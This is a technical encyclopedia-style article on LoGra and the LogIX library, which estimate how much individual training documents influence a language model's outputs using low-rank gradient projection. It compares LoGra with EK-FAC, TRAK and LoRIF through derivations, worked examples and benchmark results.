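# LoGra and LogIX: influence functions for large language models by low-rank gradient projection

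## Influence functions and why they are expensive for language models

LoGra estimates how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a given output of the model, and LogIX is the open-source library that implements it. Sang Keun Choe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Toronto and other institutions introduced both in May 2024 in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. The paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025). LoGra has since become a standard point of comparison. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoGra's way of compressing data to handle a model with 70 billion parameters.

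Researchers usually call this task training data attribution, and they use it to debug models, select data and look for poisoned or leaked documents. Choe and colleagues prefer the term data valuation because their motive is partly economic. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the people who supplied it mostly receive no credit. Attribution could provide a technical basis for crediting or paying them. However, LoGra only produces scores, and Choe and colleagues decline to say how to turn a score into a payment because, they argue, society has no agreed norm for valuing data. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a pricing scheme for training data and reports that it raises both sellers' earnings and buyers' performance per dollar.

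### The influence formula

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution to a model's output is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the document, training the model again, and checking how much worse or better the new model predicts that output. This takes a full training run per document, which is infeasible for a corpus of millions of documents. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate the effect of deleting a document, without retraining.

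The formula combines two per-example gradients and a Hessian. The loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts it, and the gradient of that loss contains one number per parameter, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. g_tr is the gradient for a training document, and g_te is the gradient for the query, the output under study. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change.

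Suppose training has stopped exactly at the minimum of the average loss over n documents. Now give one document a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts by some amount Δθ, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. To first order this condition is H Δθ + ε g_tr = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g_tr. Deleting the document is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ g_tr. The dot product of this shift with the query gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss. Dropping the constant 1/n leaves the influence score:

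influence = g_teᵀ H⁻¹ g_tr

A positive score means that the query's loss would rise without the document, so the document helped. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the score because they define influence as the effect of giving a document more weight, not of removing the document. The LoGra paper omits the minus sign.

A two-parameter example shows how the inverse Hessian changes an influence estimate. Let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, let the query gradient be g_te = (2, 1), and let the training document's gradient be g_tr = (2, −1). The dot product of the two gradients is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, which suggests that the document is helpful. But H⁻¹ g_tr = (0.5, −1), and its dot product with g_te is 1 − 1 = 0, so the document's estimated effect on the query is zero. The training loss curves more steeply along the first parameter, so deleting the document moves the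 minimum less in that direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by reducing the first parameter's contribution from 4 to 1, which cancels the −1 from the second.

The same thing happens with real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against one test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of those 7s turned out to be harmful once the inverse Hessian was included.

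### Damping and the curvature matrix

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, but neither assumption holds for a language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) points out that a large network has many equally good minima and that developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative eigenvalues, which mean that the loss curves downward in some directions.

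Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. For an ordinary language model, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, the average of the outer products g gᵀ (tables of all pairwise products of the entries of a gradient g). Strictly, these gradients should come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. LoGra's derivation instead uses gradients from the real training text, which gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix. This saves computation because the method needs those gradients anyway, but Grosse and colleagues warn that the empirical version has less favourable properties. Here, "curvature matrix" means the Hessian or any of these substitutes.

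The other part of the repair is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹ and near-zero eigenvalues no longer have huge inverses. In their experiments, Choe and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue for every layer, following Grosse and colleagues. In the two-parameter example the mean eigenvalue is 2.5, so λ is 0.25 and the score changes from 0 to 4/4.25 − 1/1.25, or about 0.14. A very large λ would make the curvature negligible, and the documents would be ranked as they are by the plain dot product. The choice of λ can therefore change which documents rank highest.

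These repairs also change what the formula estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, the damped score approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one extra document, rather than retraining it from scratch. The adjustment includes a penalty on changes to the model's other predictions and its parameters. They do not settle how well this local quantity captures what happens over a whole training run.

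### Two separate costs

The first obstacle researchers noticed was inverting the curvature matrix H. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building H by using an iterative solver that only multiplies it by vectors. They compute H⁻¹ g_te once per query, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. But Grosse and colleagues note that such solvers often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) still describes influence functions as intractable at the scale of large language models, and compresses gradients instead.

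Even with a perfect method of inversion, the training gradients would require large amounts of storage or computation. According to the LogIX documentation, the gradient of a single training example is about as large as the whole model. For an 8-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number, that is 32 GB, so storing the gradients of a million documents would take 32 petabytes. The alternative is to recompute them for each query. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a full pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which they put in the millions of dollars.

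Li and colleagues describe the resulting choice between recomputing the training gradients, which is slow, and storing them in compressed form, which loses some accuracy and takes up a lot of disk space. EK-FAC recomputes the gradients, while TRAK stores them compressed.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) was originally developed for optimization. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Two of them, Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, also co-wrote the LoGra paper.

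The method first treats the layers as independent. The curvature matrix then splits into one block per layer, and the influence score becomes a sum of per-layer scores. The blocks are still far too big. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has roughly 280 trillion entries.

EK-FAC shrinks the block by using the structure of the gradients that backpropagation computes. For a single token, a layer's gradient is the outer product of two short vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient s of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If a and s vary independently, the block factors into the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix made of copies of S, each multiplied by one entry of A. Here A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of s sᵀ, so both are in effect small covariance matrices. In the example, each has about 17 million entries,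 and inverting the block requires only the inverses of A and S.

The eigenvalue correction makes up for part of the error that comes from treating inputs and output gradients as independent. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S pairs one eigenvector of A with one of S. The older K-FAC method assigns each pair the product of their two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the same eigenvectors but measures the curvature along them directly. It makes another pass over a sample of data, projects each gradient onto each eigenvector, and averages the squares. This yields one corrected eigenvalue per weight, a manageable number. In this pass Grosse and colleagues sum each gradient over all the tokens of a sequence, so the corrected values also reflect correlations between tokens, which A and S leave out. Damping then just adds λ to every eigenvalue. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, the program rotates the gradient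 into the eigenvector coordinates, divides by the damped eigenvalues, and rotates back.

EK-FAC is fitted once per model, and applying the inverse afterwards takes little compute. The remaining step is a dot product with the gradient of every candidate document. EK-FAC doesn't help with this step, because it compresses the curvature matrix but leaves the training gradients at full size. Storing the gradients would not save time even with enough disk space, because loading one takes longer than computing it again, as Grosse and colleagues found.

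They tried two ways to reduce the computation. One was to filter the corpus by keyword overlap and score only the 10,000 best matches for each query. This takes much less compute, but it misses documents that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording, which are some of the most interesting ones. The other was query batching. After applying the inverse, the program compresses the query gradients into products of thin matrices (rank 32 proved accurate enough). Hundreds of them then fit in memory, so the program can compute each training gradient once for the whole batch. But it discards the training gradients as it goes and has to recompute them for the next batch. That is tolerable for a study with a fixed list of queries, but a service that credits writers each time a model answers a question would have to process the corpus repeatedly.

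### TRAK and the price of random projection

*TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) makes the training gradients small enough to store. It first replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. For each example, the output is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This makes the approximation a logistic regression whose input features are gradients, and statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981.

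These features have one entry per model parameter, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to k numbers. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this projection approximately preserves dot products with high probability. Park and colleagues used values of k between 1,000 and 20,000. TRAK then stacks the projected training gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ and computes ΦᵀΦ, which serves as the curvature matrix in the projected space. With k = 4,000, this matrix has 16 million entries, which is small enough for an ordinary computer to invert.

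The score of training example i is φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), where φ denotes a projected gradient and pᵢ is the model's probability for the correct answer on that example. The last factor reduces the weight of examples that the model already predicts with confidence. Yu and colleagues show that the gradients of the log-odds and the ordinary loss differ by this same factor, so the score is very nearly the influence formula with every gradient projected. Park and colleagues note that one can derive the same estimator from influence functions and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

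Finally, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and in some settings sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues used 10 models in their experiments with a small language model and 100 in some image tasks. Training a large language model that many times for attribution is impractical, so at that scale the useful part of TRAK is the projection.

A projected gradient of 4,000 numbers takes 16 kilobytes of storage instead of 32 GB, so a million of them fit into 16 GB. The computation is split into a logging phase, which passes over the corpus once and stores the projected gradients, and a query phase, which scores them against each new output.

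The projection itself also takes a lot of memory and arithmetic. The random matrix needs one row for each of the k output numbers, and every row is as long as the gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each row takes another 32 GB, and 4,000 rows take 128 terabytes. Park and colleagues had this problem even with a model of 300 million weights, for which they calculated that the matrix would exceed 1 terabyte at k = 1,024. Their software therefore generates the random entries as it needs them instead of storing them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this still leaves 32 trillion multiplications per document, and the program still has to produce the full 32 GB gradient before it can shrink it.

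Choosing a much smaller k can make influential documents hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that projection can shrink the score of a truly influential example by a factor of order k/d, where d is the length of the original gradient, while the bound on the scores of unrelated examples falls only with the square root of k/d. If k/d is one in ten thousand, the real signal may shrink ten-thousandfold and the bound on the noise only a hundredfold. Li and colleagues likewise find in experiments that attribution improves substantially as the projected gradients get longer. A practical method therefore needs a fairly large projection without the giant matrix or the full gradient. LoGra achieves this with a two-sided projection, which shrinks a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately before combining them.

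## The LoGra algorithm and the mathematical case for it

Each token's contribution to a linear layer's gradient is a product of the layer's input a and its output gradient s, a structure that EK-FAC also uses. Both vectors are already in memory during backpropagation, so LoGra can project each one to fewer dimensions and multiply the results, without first computing the full gradient. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* treats convolutional layers the same way because they also amount to matrix multiplications.

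### Projecting the two factors

The derivation uses the Kronecker product. For two vectors, a ⊗ s multiplies the whole of s by each entry of a in turn and joins the results into one long vector. If a = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1), then a ⊗ s = (3, −1, 6, −2). For a document of T tokens, the layer's gradient is a sum of such products:

g = a₁ ⊗ s₁ + a₂ ⊗ s₂ + … + a_T ⊗ s_T

An ordinary projection multiplies g by an arbitrary matrix P. Choe and colleagues require P to have the form P_i ⊗ P_o, where P_i has k_i rows and acts on the layer's inputs, and P_o has k_o rows and acts on its output gradients. Kronecker products obey the rule (P_i ⊗ P_o)(a ⊗ s) = (P_i a) ⊗ (P_o s), so the projected gradient is

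P g = (P_i a₁) ⊗ (P_o s₁) + … + (P_i a_T) ⊗ (P_o s_T)

To check the rule on the example, let P_i = (1, 1) and P_o = (1, −1). Then P_i ⊗ P_o = (1, −1, 1, −1), and its dot product with the full gradient (3, −1, 6, −2) is 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 12. Projecting the factors first gives P_i a = 1 + 2 = 3 and P_o s = 3 + 1 = 4, whose product is also 12. Projecting early therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. Any loss comes from the small size of the projection and from restricting P to the form P_i ⊗ P_o.

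The savings are large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of 16.8 million entries. With k_i = k_o = 64, the setting for the paper's large language models, LoGra reduces this to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. P_i and P_o together hold 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, whereas an unstructured projection to the same length needs 4,096 × 16.8 million, or 68.7 billion. In general, for a layer with p weights and a projection to k numbers, the cost falls from O(pk) to O(√(pk)). (The LoGra paper writes n for p.)

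This formula leaves out the length of the document. LoGra repeats its multiplications for each token, while an unstructured projection is applied once, to the finished gradient. For a document of 512 tokens, LoGra needs about 270 million multiplications in this layer. The unstructured method needs about 77 billion, including 8.6 billion to compute the gradient.

The 4,096 numbers describe one layer, so a model with a hundred such layers stores about 400,000 per document. Making k_i and k_o much larger is difficult because of the curvature matrix. Like TRAK, LoGra computes it from the projected training gradients, and then scores each document with

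influence ≈ (P g_te)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (P g_tr)

At k_i = k_o = 64, the matrix P H Pᵀ has 16.8 million entries per layer. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) calculate in *GRASS* that at 256 it would have about 4.3 billion, which is hard to store and harder to invert. When the matrix is small enough to store and invert, LoGra can use the projected curvature directly, without EK-FAC's approximation.

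### Reading the gradient from an added layer

A programmer could implement the formula by intercepting a and s in every layer. Choe and colleagues found a simpler way, which is to add a small side branch to each layer. The branch consists of an encoder P_i, a bottleneck matrix B with k_o rows and k_i columns, and a decoder P_oᵀ. The layer's output becomes

W a + P_oᵀ B P_i a

B starts at zero, so the branch changes neither the output nor the gradients passed to earlier layers. But the gradient with respect to B is not zero, because changing B changes the output by P_oᵀ (change in B) P_i a, and the effect on the loss is the dot product of that change with s. The gradient with respect to B is therefore the sum over tokens of (P_o s)(P_i a)ᵀ, which is the projected gradient arranged as a matrix.

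In the numerical example, B is a single number b. The branch adds b × 3 × (1, −1) to the output, and the dot product with s = (3, −1) is 12b. The derivative with respect to b is 12, as before. Standard automatic differentiation computes this. The program only has to keep the gradient of B separate for each document instead of summing it over the batch.

The branch resembles LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them, with no bottleneck matrix between the two. By default, Hugging Face's *LoRA* implementation fills the first matrix with random values and the second with zeros, so the model's output is also unchanged at the start. LoRA then updates both matrices during training, whereas LoGra keeps P_i and P_o fixed and B at zero, and stores B's gradient without applying it.

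The bottleneck also lets the projection compress the gradient on both the input and output sides. In a LoRA pair at initialization, the second matrix is all zeros, so the first matrix has zero gradient. The second matrix's gradient is compressed only on the input side, and has 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 entries in the example layer. The attribution methods DataInf and LESS use LoRA gradients, but Choe and colleagues point out that these methods apply only to fine-tuning, whereas LoGra also works for pretraining data.

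In the published example code for the language-model experiments, LoGra adds branches only to the linear layers of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, so the score does not include the attention weights. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a paper on pruning, describes rank-64 random matrices on these layers as LoGra's default. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, likewise splits its projection into one matrix per side.

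### Lemma 1: damping as a soft projection

Compressing 16.8 million numbers to 4,096 discards information, so Choe and colleagues give a reason to trust the resulting scores. They argue that damping already suppresses most directions in parameter space, and that projection does something similar but with a sharp cutoff.

Let e_j and λ_j be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the curvature matrix H, and let λ be the damping constant. Write each gradient as a sum of components c_j √λ_j e_j, so that c_j measures the gradient along e_j relative to the curvature there. Lemma 1 states that

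g_teᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_tr = Σ_j [λ_j / (λ_j + λ)] c_tr,j c_te,j, with the average of c_j² ≈ 1

The first part follows by algebra, since each of the two gradients contributes a factor √λ_j and the damped inverse divides by λ_j + λ. The second part assumes that the empirical Fisher matrix can stand in for the Hessian. Then λ_j equals the average squared component of the training gradients along e_j. This is also λ_j times the average of c_j², so the average of c_j² must be 1. The second part also assumes that query gradients follow roughly the same distribution as training gradients, which Choe and colleagues justify by noting that the queries are samples from the model itself. This approximation is rough, since a model's answers to prompts can differ a good deal from its training text.

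If the coefficients have the same typical size in every direction, the weight λ_j / (λ_j + λ) determines how much a direction can typically contribute. LoGra's experiments set λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. If that mean is 1, an eigenvalue of 10 gets a weight of 0.99, an eigenvalue of 1 gets 0.91, 0.1 gets 0.5, and 0.001 gets about 0.01. Damping thus removes most of the contribution from directions of very low curvature, and projecting onto only the high-curvature directions would remove all of it.

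However, many small weights can add up to a large total. For example, 1,000 directions could include ten with an eigenvalue of 90.1 and 990 with an eigenvalue of 0.1, which again gives a mean of 1. The ten large directions hold 90% of the total curvature, but their weights sum to only about 10. The other 990 have a weight of 0.5 each, or 495 together, so projecting onto the top ten would discard 98% of the total weight. The argument for keeping only large components therefore depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, which the lemma does not specify.

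### PCA or random matrices

Lemma 1 suggests choosing P_i and P_o to keep the directions of highest curvature. Choe and colleagues find these directions using K-FAC's approximation of a layer's curvature, A ⊗ S. LoGra-PCA takes the top k_i eigenvectors of A as the rows of P_i and the top k_o eigenvectors of S as the rows of P_o. This amounts to principal component analysis, without subtracting the mean, on the layer's inputs and on its output gradients.

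The selection is only approximate even if K-FAC is exact, because LoGra must keep every pairing of the chosen eigenvectors. Suppose A has eigenvalues 100 and 1, S has eigenvalues 10, 9 and 8, and LoGra keeps the top two from each. It then retains the products 1,000, 900, 10 and 9 but drops 100 × 8 = 800, which is far larger than 10 or 9.

The alternative, LoGra-random, fills both matrices with random numbers. Their rows do not favour directions of high curvature, so Lemma 1 does not directly support this choice. Yet Choe and colleagues used random matrices in all their experiments on billion-parameter models, which produced the best-known LoGra results. They did so because PCA, which had beaten random matrices on image tasks, did relatively poorly on the small language model GPT-2. They suspect the cause was their K-FAC implementation, which used the formula for simple networks and ignored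 the sharing of weights across tokens in a Transformer. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the PCA matrices may have missed the large components of GPT-2's curvature.

### How long a random projection must be

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing theory in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*. They start from the fact that the usual justification, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, concerns distances between gradients, whereas an influence score also depends on the inverse of a matrix that projection changes.

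Without damping, the projection P preserves all scores exactly if it maps no nonzero vector in the span of the training gradients to zero. Otherwise, no guarantee of relative accuracy is possible, because some nonzero g in that span has P g = 0, so its true influence on itself is positive but its projected influence is zero. The projected length k must therefore be at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a model with far more parameters than examples, this rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so k would have to grow with the dataset.

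Damping replaces the rank with a smaller number, the effective dimension:

d(λ) = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + λ)

The terms are the weights in Lemma 1. Their sum is roughly the number of directions with curvature above λ, with those near λ counted partially. In the example with 1,000 directions, it is about 505. Hu and colleagues prove that a random projection with k on the order of d(λ)/ε² keeps the error within ε, in suitable units, with high probability. They also prove that Gaussian projections cannot do better in the worst case. In a direction where the curvature is far below λ, the damping term dominates the matrix both before and after projection, so even a large relative error in the curvature hardly affects the inverse. A random projection therefore does not have to identify the important directions, as long as k is large enough.

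A small ε can still allow a large error, because the error bound is ε times the geometric mean of the two gradients' undamped self-influences (each gradient's influence on itself). Averaged over the training set, self-influence equals the rank without damping and d(λ) with damping. If the rank is 5,000 and d(λ) is 500, then ε = 0.1 allows an error of about 500, as large as the average damped self-influence. A useful guarantee for individual scores may therefore need a much smaller ε and a much larger projection dimension.

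LoGra's two-sided form raises the requirement further. Hu and colleagues show that k_i and k_o must each grow in proportion to 1/ε² because each matrix has to be accurate on its own side, so their product grows as 1/ε⁴. To halve the error, an ordinary random projection needs about four times as many numbers per document, and a two-sided one needs about sixteen times as many. LoGra saves arithmetic and memory during projection but may have to store longer vectors for the same guarantee. The theorem assumes that the curvature is itself a Kronecker product, as in K-FAC. LoGra doesn't assume this of its projected curvature matrix, so the result is only an approximate guide to its behaviour.

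Another source of error, which the paper calls leakage, affects new queries. Part of a query's gradient may lie outside the span of the training gradients. That part contributes nothing to the true score, but a random projection mixes it with the rest and can produce a false contribution. The bound on leakage again requires k to scale with the full rank, and it worsens as λ shrinks. Leakage matters for LoGra because its queries are usually new model outputs.

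In practice the errors were smaller than these bounds allow. Hu and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, using ordinary sparse random projections. The error began to fall once k reached about d(λ), and a k of 10 to 100 times d(λ) was enough for good results. By that rule, LoGra's 4,096 numbers would be enough for a layer with an effective dimension of roughly 40 to 400. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to two-sided projections of language models, since the experiments included neither.

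### The best possible linear compression

A random projection does not use what is known about the training gradients. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) ask which k numbers per document are best to store when future queries are unknown. They first multiply the query and training gradients each by (H + λI)^(−1/2), which splits the inverse curvature evenly between them. The influence score is then the dot product of these "half-whitened" gradients.

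The worst-case error for a training document is the largest squared error that any query can produce, among queries whose half-whitened gradient has length at most 1. The goal is to minimise the average of this error over the training documents. The worst query's half-whitened gradient points along the part of the document's half-whitened gradient that the compression loses, so the squared error equals the squared length of that part. Minimising the average is therefore the problem that PCA solves. The best linear compression keeps the top k principal components of the half-whitened training gradients, and the remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

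If the average outer product of the training gradients equals the curvature matrix, as Lemma 1 assumes, these eigenvalues are again λ_j / (λ_j + λ). They increase with λ_j, so the best directions to keep are those of highest curvature. The proposition thus proves the intuition behind LoGra-PCA under that assumption. It also shows how much error a short projection leaves. In the 1,000-direction example, even the best ten numbers leave an error of 495 out of 505.

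LoGra-PCA falls short of this optimum because it must keep every pairing of the eigenvectors it selects and because it relies on K-FAC's estimate of the curvature. Heo and colleagues address both problems. They use EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues to choose individual pairs, up to 262,144 per layer, and then run PCA on actual training gradients projected onto those directions. The PCA step needs a dense matrix, which takes about 1 GB per layer when it reduces 262,144 numbers to 2,048. LoGra avoids this memory use by projecting with two small matrices.

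### Directions of low curvature

In Lemma 1 and the two 2026 papers, the damped influence score is the quantity to preserve. But the real aim is to predict the effect of retraining the model on different data, and the directions that damping suppresses may help with that prediction.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested this on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing. They used an iterative solver to compute the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the query gradient, then projected the solution onto nested sets of EK-FAC eigenvectors, with minimum eigenvalues ranging from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They scored each version by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Keeping only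 the directions of high curvature lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the solution had converged in those directions, because the solution was still improving in flatter directions.

This counts against the reasoning behind LoGra-PCA, and Wang and colleagues, who include Bae and Grosse, cite LoGra as a method that may discard such directions. The results are consistent with Lemma 1, which correctly describes the damped score whether or not that score predicts retraining. Hu and colleagues found that stronger damping made the scores easier to preserve under projection, but an intermediate value gave the best LDS. Wang and colleagues used very light damping, λ = 0.0001, to make the effect of the flat directions visible. Heavier damping would give those directions less weight in the scores, so the experiment does not establish how much accuracy LoGra loses on a language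 model.

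## Tests of accuracy

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to retrain the model on different data and see whether its outputs change as the method predicts. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* uses two such tests, the brittleness test and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), on models small enough to retrain many times.

In the brittleness test, the experimenter removes the k highest-scoring training examples for a test item, retrains the model with several random seeds, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means the method found examples that mattered.

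The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests scores across the whole training set. The experimenter draws many random subsets, usually half the size of the full set, and trains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its documents' scores. Suppose documents A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. The subset {A, B} then has a sum of 7, {A, D} has 4 and {C, D} has 0, so the model trained on {A, B} should predict the query best and the one trained on {C, D} worst. LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured results. It is 1 if the order is right and near 0 if the scores are useless. Multiplying every score by ten would not change LDS, so a high LDS does not show that the predicted changes in loss are the right size.

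### The original experiments

Choe and colleagues used three small models: a three-layer network on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and GPT-2 on WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They set k_i = k_o = 128, which gives 16,384 numbers per layer.

The brittleness test on images used 100 test images that the model classified correctly under all five random seeds. It counted how many the model misclassified after retraining without the top-ranked training examples, averaged over three retrainings. For GPT-2, the test measured the rise in perplexity on 50 test sequences. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The LDS test used 100 subsets, each containing half the training data. To average out the randomness of training, it used 20 models per subset on CIFAR-10, 10 on FashionMNIST and 5 on WikiText.

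LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above TRAK, the plain dot product of gradients, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. PCA initialization helped only on the image tasks. Choe and colleagues attribute LoGra's accuracy to its relatively high-dimensional projection and to computing the projected curvature directly, without EK-FAC's factorization. The abstract of the 2025 conference version still describes the accuracy as competitive with more computationally demanding methods.

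The comparison with TRAK is less informative than it looks. Choe and colleagues report no TRAK result for WikiText because they found no public implementation for language modelling. They also allowed each method only one fully trained model, which is realistic for large language models, but TRAK normally averages over several.

The compression was also fairly mild. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so compressing its gradient to 16,384 numbers is a 144-fold reduction. In the experiments on billion-parameter models, LoGra compresses the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs by a factor of 4,096. The small-scale results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the billion-parameter setting LoGra is known for.

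### How accuracy depends on projection size

Li and colleagues measured this dependence on GPT-2, which they trained from scratch on subsets of WikiText-103. The full training set has about 233,000 examples, and they again used 100 half-size subsets, with five models per subset. The table gives their results and the time needed to score all 487 queries. Its second column shows how many numbers each method stores per training example for the 768-by-3,072 layer.

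| Method | Numbers stored for the layer | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | none (recomputes gradients) | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 30,720 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 36,864 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra | 9,216 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 960 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF | 240 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| LoGra | 2,304 | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
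| Gradient dot product | 36,864 | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

LoGra's LDS falls by more than half as the projection shrinks. Even its largest setting, which uses over twice as many numbers for this layer as the original experiments did, scores about a fifth lower than EK-FAC. This gap is wider than the slight one reported in 2024, although the training procedure and dataset differ. The usual setting for large models, 4,096 numbers per layer, lies between the two smaller LoGra settings in the table. It may well be too small for a layer many times the size of GPT-2's, but the number of directions that matter could grow more slowly than the layer.

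The dot product in the last row uses a projection as large as the one in the largest LoGra setting but omits the curvature matrix. Its LDS is less than a fifth of LoGra's, so most of LoGra's accuracy here depends on the curvature.

LoRIF starts with LoGra's two-sided projection and compresses the result again. The projected gradient of one layer is a matrix, which Li and colleagues approximate by the product of two thin matrices with c columns each. For the example layer they can then afford a projection to 192 × 768, or 147,456 numbers, and store only 960 of them when c = 1. The full curvature matrix at that size would take more than 80 GB, so LoRIF keeps only its r strongest directions. In a direction with curvature σ², the damped inverse can be written as

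1/(σ² + λ) = 1/λ − σ²/(λ(σ² + λ))

LoRIF divides the plain dot product of the gradients by λ, then subtracts the second term for the r directions it kept, treating the curvature in all other directions as zero. For the same amount of storage, a rough approximation of a long projection was more accurate than a closer approximation of a short one. In the table, LoRIF with 960 numbers nearly matches LoGra with 9,216 in accuracy.

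Li and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of actual retraining, which influence functions are meant to replace. On a small task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and retrained GPT-2 with 50 pairs of matched seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.365 for LoGra and 0.397 for LoRIF. The scores clearly contain information about the effects of removing single examples, but they rank those effects only loosely.

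These figures can be meaningfully compared only within one experiment, because a method's score depends on the setup. For example, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.221 for EK-FAC on Pythia-14M, a much smaller language model fine-tuned on WikiText, also with 100 half-size subsets.

Heo and colleagues made such a comparison on GPT-2, this time fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Their method, EOGP, selects directions with EK-FAC and PCA and then stores only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per layer. With 96 KB per example it had a higher LDS than LoGra, LoRIF or GraSS with 1,536 KB. The larger budget corresponds to LoGra's original setting of 128 × 128 numbers for each of GPT-2's 48 linear layers. Both budgets hold about 786,000 coordinates, at one bit each for EOGP and sixteen for LoGra. EOGP must therefore owe its advantage to better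 coordinates, since rounding them to one bit can only discard information. (The budgets leave out the projection matrices, which all examples share.)

In a second test, similar to the brittleness test, Heo and colleagues added up each training passage's influence on 50 validation passages, removed the 50 to 300 training passages with the highest totals, and retrained the model. Perplexity rose more when they used EOGP to select the passages than when they used the other compression methods.

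### Substitutes for retraining on larger models

Retraining a model with 7 or 70 billion parameters hundreds of times is too expensive, so Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score. For each query, they train the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked training examples and measure how much the probability of the query's text increases.

OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B were tested on the data used for supervised fine-tuning, with 1,000 model responses as queries. On the 7B model, LoGra scored 0.55%, the gradient dot product 0.41% and representation similarity 0.14%. LoRIF scored 0.99% with less than half of LoGra's storage. On the 70B model, LoGra scored 0.18% and LoRIF up to 0.39%.

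Storage limits constrained LoGra in these tests. On the 7B model, Li and colleagues shrank each side of a layer 128-fold, which would leave 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a quarter of the number in LoGra's own large-model experiments. On the 70B model, they shrank each side 512-fold. The results are good evidence that LoRIF makes better use of a given amount of storage, but they don't show how well LoGra would do with more.

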